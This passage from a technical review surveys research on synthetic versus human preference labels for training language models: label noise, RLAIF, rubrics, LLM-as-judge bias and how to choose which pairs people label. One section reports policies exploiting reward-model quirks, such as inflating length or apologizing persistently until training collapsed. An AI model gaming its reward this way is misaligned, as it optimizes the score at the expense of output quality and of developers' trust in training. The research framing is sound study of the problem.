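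The scores of the outputs help explain this. Where the small labeler and people agreed, the preferred output scored 2.27 points higher on average. Where they disagreed, the output people preferred scored only 0.36 points higher. Across all pairs, the outputs the labeler preferred scored 1.23 points higher, about 81 percent of the lead for the outputs people preferred. If the same number of disagreements had fallen on random pairs, the labeler's preferred outputs would have scored only about 0.32 points higher.

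However, the scoring model agreed with the small labeler in 44 percent of the cases where the labeler and people disagreed, so some of the labeler's "errors" were not errors. The experiment therefore overstates how harmless real mistakes are.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran a cleaner test by treating a large reward model's preferences as correct. They sampled pairs of outputs to the same prompt from a small policy, labeled them with the reward model, flipped a chosen share of the labels and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO. The win rate was how often the trained policy's output scored higher than the original policy's.

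When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, another 10 points of error lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, but it made the policy worse when half were wrong and the labels therefore carried no information.

The $(1-2e)^2$ formula explains the shape of this decline. Labels with 30 percent errors keep 16 percent of their information, and those with 45 percent errors keep 1 percent. A large dataset can lose most of its information before the loss matters. For summaries, Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each of about 93,000 posts, so labels with 45 percent errors would still carry as much information as about 3,700 perfect labels.

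However, an experiment by Gao and colleagues counts against the claim that errors on close pairs do less harm. It compared random flips with two kinds of error concentrated on close pairs, one based on the Bradley–Terry formula and the other on the signal-to-noise model. At the same error rate, all three did about equal harm. This may be partly because a win rate measures how often an output is better, not by how much. The pairs also came from one small policy, so they may have had too few large gaps in quality for it to matter which pairs were mislabeled. The calculation that errors on close pairs do less harm is correct for a single choice between two outputs, but the evidence that this carries over to training is mixed.

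### Training seeks out what the labeler overrates

Errors on close pairs do little harm only if they are random. If a labeler always picks the longer of two equally good outputs, no single choice is harmful, but the policy can learn to keep making its outputs longer, long after the extra length starts making them worse.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, show that popular reward models often score equally good outputs differently. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Skywork V1 gave one correct name a score of −1.3, another correct name −19.3, and a wrong name −18.8. In theory, even a reward model that never ranks a worse output above a better one can have this problem. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect it because they treat one output in each pair as better. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the policy can learn to exploit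 these differences because they form a pattern rather than noise that averages out.

Their remedy is to ignore score differences smaller than the reward model's uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, they score each output several times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much the scores vary. They then give the same reward to outputs whose scores are indistinguishable. On tests of math and instruction following, policies trained this way were never significantly worse than those trained on the original scores and were often much better.

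*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to outputs containing apologies. The policy then learned to apologize persistently, and training collapsed.

A labeler can be right on most pairs and still mislead a policy that seeks the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies a simple way of using a reward model, which is to sample $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, taking more samples helps at first and then hurts. The highest-scoring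 wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

$$n^{\star} = e^{k^2/2}, \qquad k = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

For example, suppose correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, the reward model ranks 74 percent of mixed pairs correctly, and the highest-scoring wrong answer matches the highest-scoring correct one after about 270,000 samples. If it is 1.4, the reward model still ranks 72 percent correctly, but this happens after about 23 samples. Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy toward the highest scores, so a few badly overrated outputs can matter more than hundreds of errors on ordinary pairs.

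### Help from a stronger labeler

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that the success of RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is weaker evidence for the value of preference labels than it seems. Developers at the time often fine-tuned a model on outputs written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step may have helped only because the labels came from a better model than the outputs did.

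To test this, they had GPT-4 write outputs for the same prompts and fine-tuned models on them without any preference labels. For every base model they tried, this fine-tuning alone matched or beat the full RLAIF recipe. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. When the stronger model supplied both the outputs and the labels, the preference step added little or nothing. The evaluation should have favored RLAIF, because the same model labeled the training pairs and scored the final policies.

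A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why correct labels may not be enough. It had 100 possible outputs, with the teacher's outputs centered on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from correctly labeled pairs of the student's outputs, because almost none of the outputs in those pairs were high quality.

This explains much of the gain in recipes where a stronger model was available to imitate, but it can't explain every success of RLAIF. In one of the helpfulness experiments of Lee and colleagues, the model scored its own outputs during training, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66 percent of the time. Geng and colleagues improved a model with preferences between outputs worse than its own, even though imitating such outputs made it worse. Preference labels can therefore improve a model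 in ways that imitation doesn't, at least when there is no better model to imitate. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people find it much harder to write an excellent answer than to recognize one.

### Close pairs late in training

Early in training, a policy can improve a great deal by learning to avoid obviously bad outputs, and an inaccurate labeler is good enough for that. Once those outputs are gone, further improvement depends on choosing slightly better outputs over good ones.

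Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, put this in mathematical form. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the scores of the starting model's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring tenth of those outputs then makes up 15 percent of what the trained model writes when $\beta$ is 1, and 63 percent when $\beta$ is 0.1. The weaker the penalty, the more the training result depends on the reward model's scores for the best outputs.

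In this theory, errors in ranking the best outputs do limited damage. If a reward model ranks the best tenth of outputs in reverse order and the rest correctly, a policy fully optimized for its score ends up at the 90th percentile of the starting model's quality. That is still a large improvement over the starting model, but the policy can't improve further until the labeler can distinguish good outputs from excellent ones.

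Zhang and colleagues tried to rank the best outputs more accurately with rubrics of weighted criteria, which an LLM checks for each output. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by identifying what distinguished the outputs in a pair. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores and had GPT-4.1 compare it with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. With the original rubrics, the trained model won 31.3 percent of comparisons on general prompts. The win rate was 33.5 percent when the rubrics were refined with one pair of good outputs, 36.8 percent with one pair from a stronger model, and 39.7 percent with four pairs of varied, very good outputs. It rose more on medical prompts, from 21.7 to 34.4 percent.

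Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, so that differences between the labeler's and evaluator's preferences would not confound the result. The gains therefore show better agreement with GPT-4.1, and people might see smaller ones. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm, but they expect those pairs to matter more as labelers improve and the outputs they compare become more alike.

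## Where synthetic labels help and where people are needed

Whether a developer can do without human labels depends on what the labels are for and how well the best available labeler makes that particular judgment.

### When the standard fits in a few sentences

Bai and colleagues used synthetic labels for harmlessness only and kept human labels for helpfulness. They defined harmlessness in about ten short principles, which they admit choosing in a fairly ad hoc way. They could then change the standard by editing a sentence instead of collecting new labels from people. The principles also let anyone see what the labels are meant to reward, which nobody could work out by reading tens of thousands of labels.

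The training had two stages:

1. A model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It then criticized its own answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, several times over. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two outputs for each harmful prompt, and a labeler chose the one that better fit a principle. The researchers trained a single reward model on these labels and the human helpfulness labels together, then used it to train the policy.

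Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at the same level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. Some of this advantage probably arose because the evaluators had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the crowdworkers who supplied the earlier human labels had rewarded evasion. A model trained on new human labels collected under the new instructions might have done as well.

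The method also needed a large labeler. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons. They wrote about half of these to be harder, because models already got well over 90 percent of the older ones right. Accuracy rose with model size, and reasoning before answering helped the larger models significantly. Averaging over five lines of reasoning helped a little more. Labelers with 52 billion parameters approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A written standard helps little if the labeler can't apply it, as in *RLCD*, where LLaMA-7B had written instructions for labeling harmlessness but got most of the labels wrong.

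### When a stronger model labels for a weaker one

In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 labeled outputs to help train much weaker open models. It scored four outputs for each prompt on several aspects, and it saw all four at once so that it would hold them to the same standard. It also gave each output an overall score without seeing the others.

A reward model trained only on these scores predicted human preferences more accurately than earlier open reward models, by over 6.3 percent on average. Only Meta's reward model for Llama 2, which was much larger and not public, did better. Mixing in other open datasets improved accuracy by a further 3.1 percent with the overall scores and 4.2 percent with the scores for separate aspects. Lambert credits the scored dataset with making DPO popular.

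These conditions favored synthetic labels. GPT-4 was far more capable than the models trained on its labels, and different models had written the outputs, so many pairs had a wide quality gap. Sharma and colleagues found that a developer in this position can sometimes get the same benefit by training a model to imitate the stronger model's outputs.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a synthetic label for a pair of summaries cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. The synthetic price covered two runs of GPT-4, one in each order, with about 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning each. For the human price, they assumed that a rater reads 304 words at Google's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. *JudgeLM* (2023) gives a similar figure of about 4 cents per GPT-4 judgment, or $4,000 for 100,000.

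At the 2026 prices Lambert gives, 100,000 labels cost under $1,000 from a model and at least $100,000 from people. The ratio of human to model prices has grown from about 11 to more than 100. The model price is for GPT-4o, and a newer labeler that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning about each pair will cost more.

Human labels are also slow to collect. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project to clean up public preference data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used fewer than 20 trained labelers, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. The labels were fairly cheap, at 10 to 70 cents each, but the team produced only 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that rate, labeling the 26 million pairs in the final dataset would have taken about 200 years.

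### Ranking whole systems

A developer comparing two systems over thousands of prompts doesn't need every label to be right, because random errors average out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that even a biased labeler can rank systems correctly if it overrates or underrates all of them by the same amount. The ranking goes wrong when the bias differs between systems.

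In the worst case, a labeler ranks systems in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Suppose a labeler answers 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a system right whenever their answers match. Suppose also that every system it marks is more accurate than the labeler and gets right everything the labeler gets right. A system with a true accuracy of 90 percent matches the labeler on the 80 percent of questions that both get right and the 10 percent that both get wrong, so it scores 90 percent. A system with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 85 percent, and a perfect one scores 80 percent. More accurate systems score lower because they correctly answer more of the questions the labeler got wrong, and the labeler marks those answers as mistakes.

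Dorner and colleagues found a milder form of this with real models. Llama-3-70B answers 79 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but when it graded the ten best models on that test, the resulting ranking was far from correct.

High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If a labeler agrees with the correct scores at a rate $r$, its estimate of a system's score can be off by up to $1-r$ in either direction. Without further assumptions, only systems that differ by more than $2(1-r)$ are certain to be ranked in the right order. At 85 percent agreement, that is 30 points. The best models often differ by two or three points, and being certain of their order would take about 99 percent agreement.

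This bound describes the worst case, and synthetic labels usually rank clearly different systems correctly, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. But collecting more synthetic labels can't show whether the bias is equal across systems. If longer outputs keep winning, either they are better or the labeler is biased toward length, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) includes a proof that the comparisons alone can't show which is true. A few trusted labels make it possible to test this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a correction may not work equally well for every system, so comparing two systems is riskier than scoring one.

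### When the labeler is no better than the model

The usual way to correct a biased labeler is to have people check a random sample of its work:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{average synthetic score} + \text{average of (human score} - \text{synthetic score) on the sample}$$

Suppose an LLM approves 70 percent of a system's outputs. On a random sample of 500 other outputs, people approve 62 percent and the LLM 67 percent. The LLM is 5 points too generous, so the corrected score is 65 percent. This removes the bias, whatever its cause. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the small human sample, and it shrinks if the LLM's scores closely track the human ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, each human label does the work of at most

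$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same data.

Their main theorem shows that if the labeler is no better at judging than the system is at its task, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. Synthetic labels can then at most double the effective number of human labels, so the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as without the LLM, however many synthetic labels are added.

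For example, suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a labeler correctly judges 90 percent of both the right and the wrong answers. The labeler flags 90 of the 100 wrong answers as wrong, but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.39, and with the labeler's help the developer needs 610 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 without it.

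The theorem assumes that scores are binary (right or wrong), that people check a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased however the labeler errs. It also assumes that the labeler agrees with the correct scores at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds. Comparing those two rates is a fair comparison of ability only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the labeler makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four.

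In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below two except when the best models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies conditions in which a corrected LLM gives a more precise estimate than people alone on a limited budget. The advantage is largest for a system that succeeds about half the time. This fits the theorem, because any labeler that is right more than half the time is better than such a system.

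The theorem is about evaluating a system, not training one, and biased labels can still improve a policy in training. But a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as a labeler, and needs people to check whether the training worked. The theorem also applies to human labelers, so if crowd workers are less accurate than the model they evaluate, their labels are much less useful than an expert's.

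### Taste and expertise

Liu and colleagues measured how often different labeling methods matched their own carefully checked human labels. They separated objective pairs, such as those that depend on facts or working code, from subjective ones.

| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and LLMs | 87% | 77% |
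| People and LLMs, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

The LLMs were 6 points behind unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points behind on subjective ones. People made the reference labels with the help of search engines and LLMs, which favors the combined methods. The similar examples also came from the same set, which may have raised the figures in the last row.

Liu and colleagues found that LLMs labeled math and code more reliably than their human labelers, who weren't experts in every area. Even trained people were often unsure about subjective pairs. When the researchers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting, and more labels from people or LLMs won't fix that. Stating the intended preference in advance improved the LLMs' labels, though the researchers consider this result preliminary.

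Developers still ask people to judge privacy, because the right answer depends on what people consider acceptable to share. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), between two and six people compared each pair of outputs from an AI agent, marked whether each output leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their choice in writing. The researchers used these labels to guide a much larger number of synthetic ones. They gave the labels to an LLM as context when it scored new outputs to the same prompt, and they trained a reward model that could score outputs to other prompts without human labels for those prompts.

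Lee and colleagues say trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased policy could seriously harm people. The same may be true for executives' decisions. *EuroExec* (2026) reports that leading models fall short of expert judgment on such decisions, and that the one AI judge it tested showed biases already known from other studies. But expert labels are hard to repeat, because once the experts are no longer available, scoring a newer model on the same terms requires redoing the whole study.

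### Choosing which pairs people label

A developer who can afford some human labels has to decide which pairs people should label. According to Lambert, later research on a broad range of tasks found that it worked best to send a set of difficult pairs to people and most of the rest to a model. To do this, the developer has to identify the difficult pairs before anyone has labeled them correctly.

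Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model for this:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. The reward model has learned whatever pattern most of the labels share, so a label it contradicts is often wrong.
3. They flip the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and have people label the pairs just above these in the ranking.
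4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the synthetic labels most likely to be right. Then they return to step 2.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 percent after people had labeled 6 percent of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent after people had labeled 7 percent. Most of the gain came from the choice of pairs. When people labeled about the same number of randomly chosen pairs, the gain was only a sixteenth as large on dialogue and a fifth as large on summaries. With no human labels, repeating the cycle left accuracy near 75 percent.

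The policies showed the same pattern. A dialogue policy trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the starting model 49.2 percent of the time, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator. The figure was 58.1 percent with selected human labels and 55.7 percent with human labels on every pair.

However, these experiments collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on existing human labels, flipped the 20 to 25 percent that conflicted with its predictions, and used the resulting labels to simulate human answers. These answers therefore largely reflect a reward model's predictions, which another reward model can learn more easily than people's real choices. People also disagree most on difficult pairs, which are the ones this method sends them. With the unflipped labels, the win rate on dialogue was only 51.0 percent. The experiment is good evidence for choosing pairs carefully,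 but 6 or 7 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share of human labels a developer would need.

### People and models working together

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs, over 99 percent of which included text written by LLMs. In the first of two stages, people labeled a small set of pairs, and LLMs labeled a larger set, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on the LLMs' labels and tested it on the human-labeled pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they added up to eight similar unlabeled pairs to the next round, and they added fewer for pairs it got right with confidence. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.

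The second stage used no human annotators. The researchers trained another reward model on the human labels alone, and kept a public pair if this model and either the first reward model or the LLMs agreed with its label. This left 26 million pairs. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. In an earlier version, 290,000 of the selected pairs were enough to beat the best previous model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million unselected pairs had brought almost no improvement.

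Liu and colleagues repeated the first round in different ways to see what people contributed. The reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points when LLMs filtered the new pairs and by 2.3 points when people did. Giving the LLMs similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points.

A second experiment shows that the human advantage came mostly from investigating each pair with good tools. People who saw only the conversation and the two outputs added little to what an LLM can do alone. They raised the score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the sets of pairs they labeled. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had an LLM's notes on what a good answer would need, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and LLMs to check facts and run code. Both experiments cover only the first round, and LLM labelers have improved since.

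These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who gained nothing by adding synthetic labels to human ones for summaries. But they combined the two kinds of label without choosing which pairs people should judge. They suggest training on synthetic labels first, then asking people to compare the improved policy's outputs. People would then be judging late in training, when the outputs in each pair are close in quality and a weak labeler is least reliable.

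### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall comparison with a list of small checks. Lambert gives an example with ten criteria for answering a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Five are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts and taking each from a different culture and period, and five are looser principles, such as using engaging language and choosing examples thoughtfully. Some rubrics also list common mistakes that lower the total score. Lambert reports that training with rubrics meaningfully improves performance in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

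Checks like these easily separate a good output from a bad one, but two good outputs may both satisfy nearly all of them. Suppose one output meets all ten criteria and another meets nine. If the labeler has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each check right, and all checks count equally, the better output scores higher 60 percent of the time. The two tie 24 percent of the time, and the worse output scores higher the remaining 16 percent. If the second output meets only five criteria, the better one scores higher 99 percent of the time. In the museum example, two good answers will pass the hard rules, so the choice between them depends on the vague principles, where a labeler is most likely to err.

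The evidence on real pairs is mixed. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 with a rubric. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores distinguished only three levels of quality, and all scores from 6 to 10 fell into the top level. This result may not apply to newer models that use a list of checks, since GPT-4 is an old labeler and a ten-point scale is cruder than such a list.

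Liu and colleagues report more encouraging results for LMUnit, a scorer that uses rubrics. In a RewardBench 2 category where several answers are equally good, its two versions scored about 90 percent, the highest of all the models compared. Rubrics may therefore help a labeler avoid inventing differences. On whether an output follows precise instructions, the two versions scored 49 and 54 percent, better than most older reward models but well below the 68 percent of the best model from Liu and colleagues. These models differ in much besides rubrics, so the results are only weak evidence about rubrics.

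In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rubrics became more useful after GPT-4.1 compared several very good outputs and added criteria for what set them apart. A rubric can separate two good outputs if one of its criteria describes the difference, but a labeler that can compare close pairs still has to notice that difference first.

### What developers disclose

Companies reveal little about how many human labels they use, and Lambert writes that industry practice is more opaque than the research literature. Lambert also writes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic labels perform about as well. The documents that Cox obtained show that OpenAI was still paying contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers in 2026, but they don't show how much those ratings count in training.

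Some developers of open models say more about where their preference data comes from. NVIDIA, for example, combines human preference data from the labeling company Scale AI with feedback from LLMs in models such as Nemotron Nano 3. Lambert knows of no study that compares different mixtures of human and synthetic labels across a broad range of tasks, or tests whether human labels give developers finer control over a product's behavior. Lambert advises starting with synthetic labels and expecting to add human ones as a project grows.
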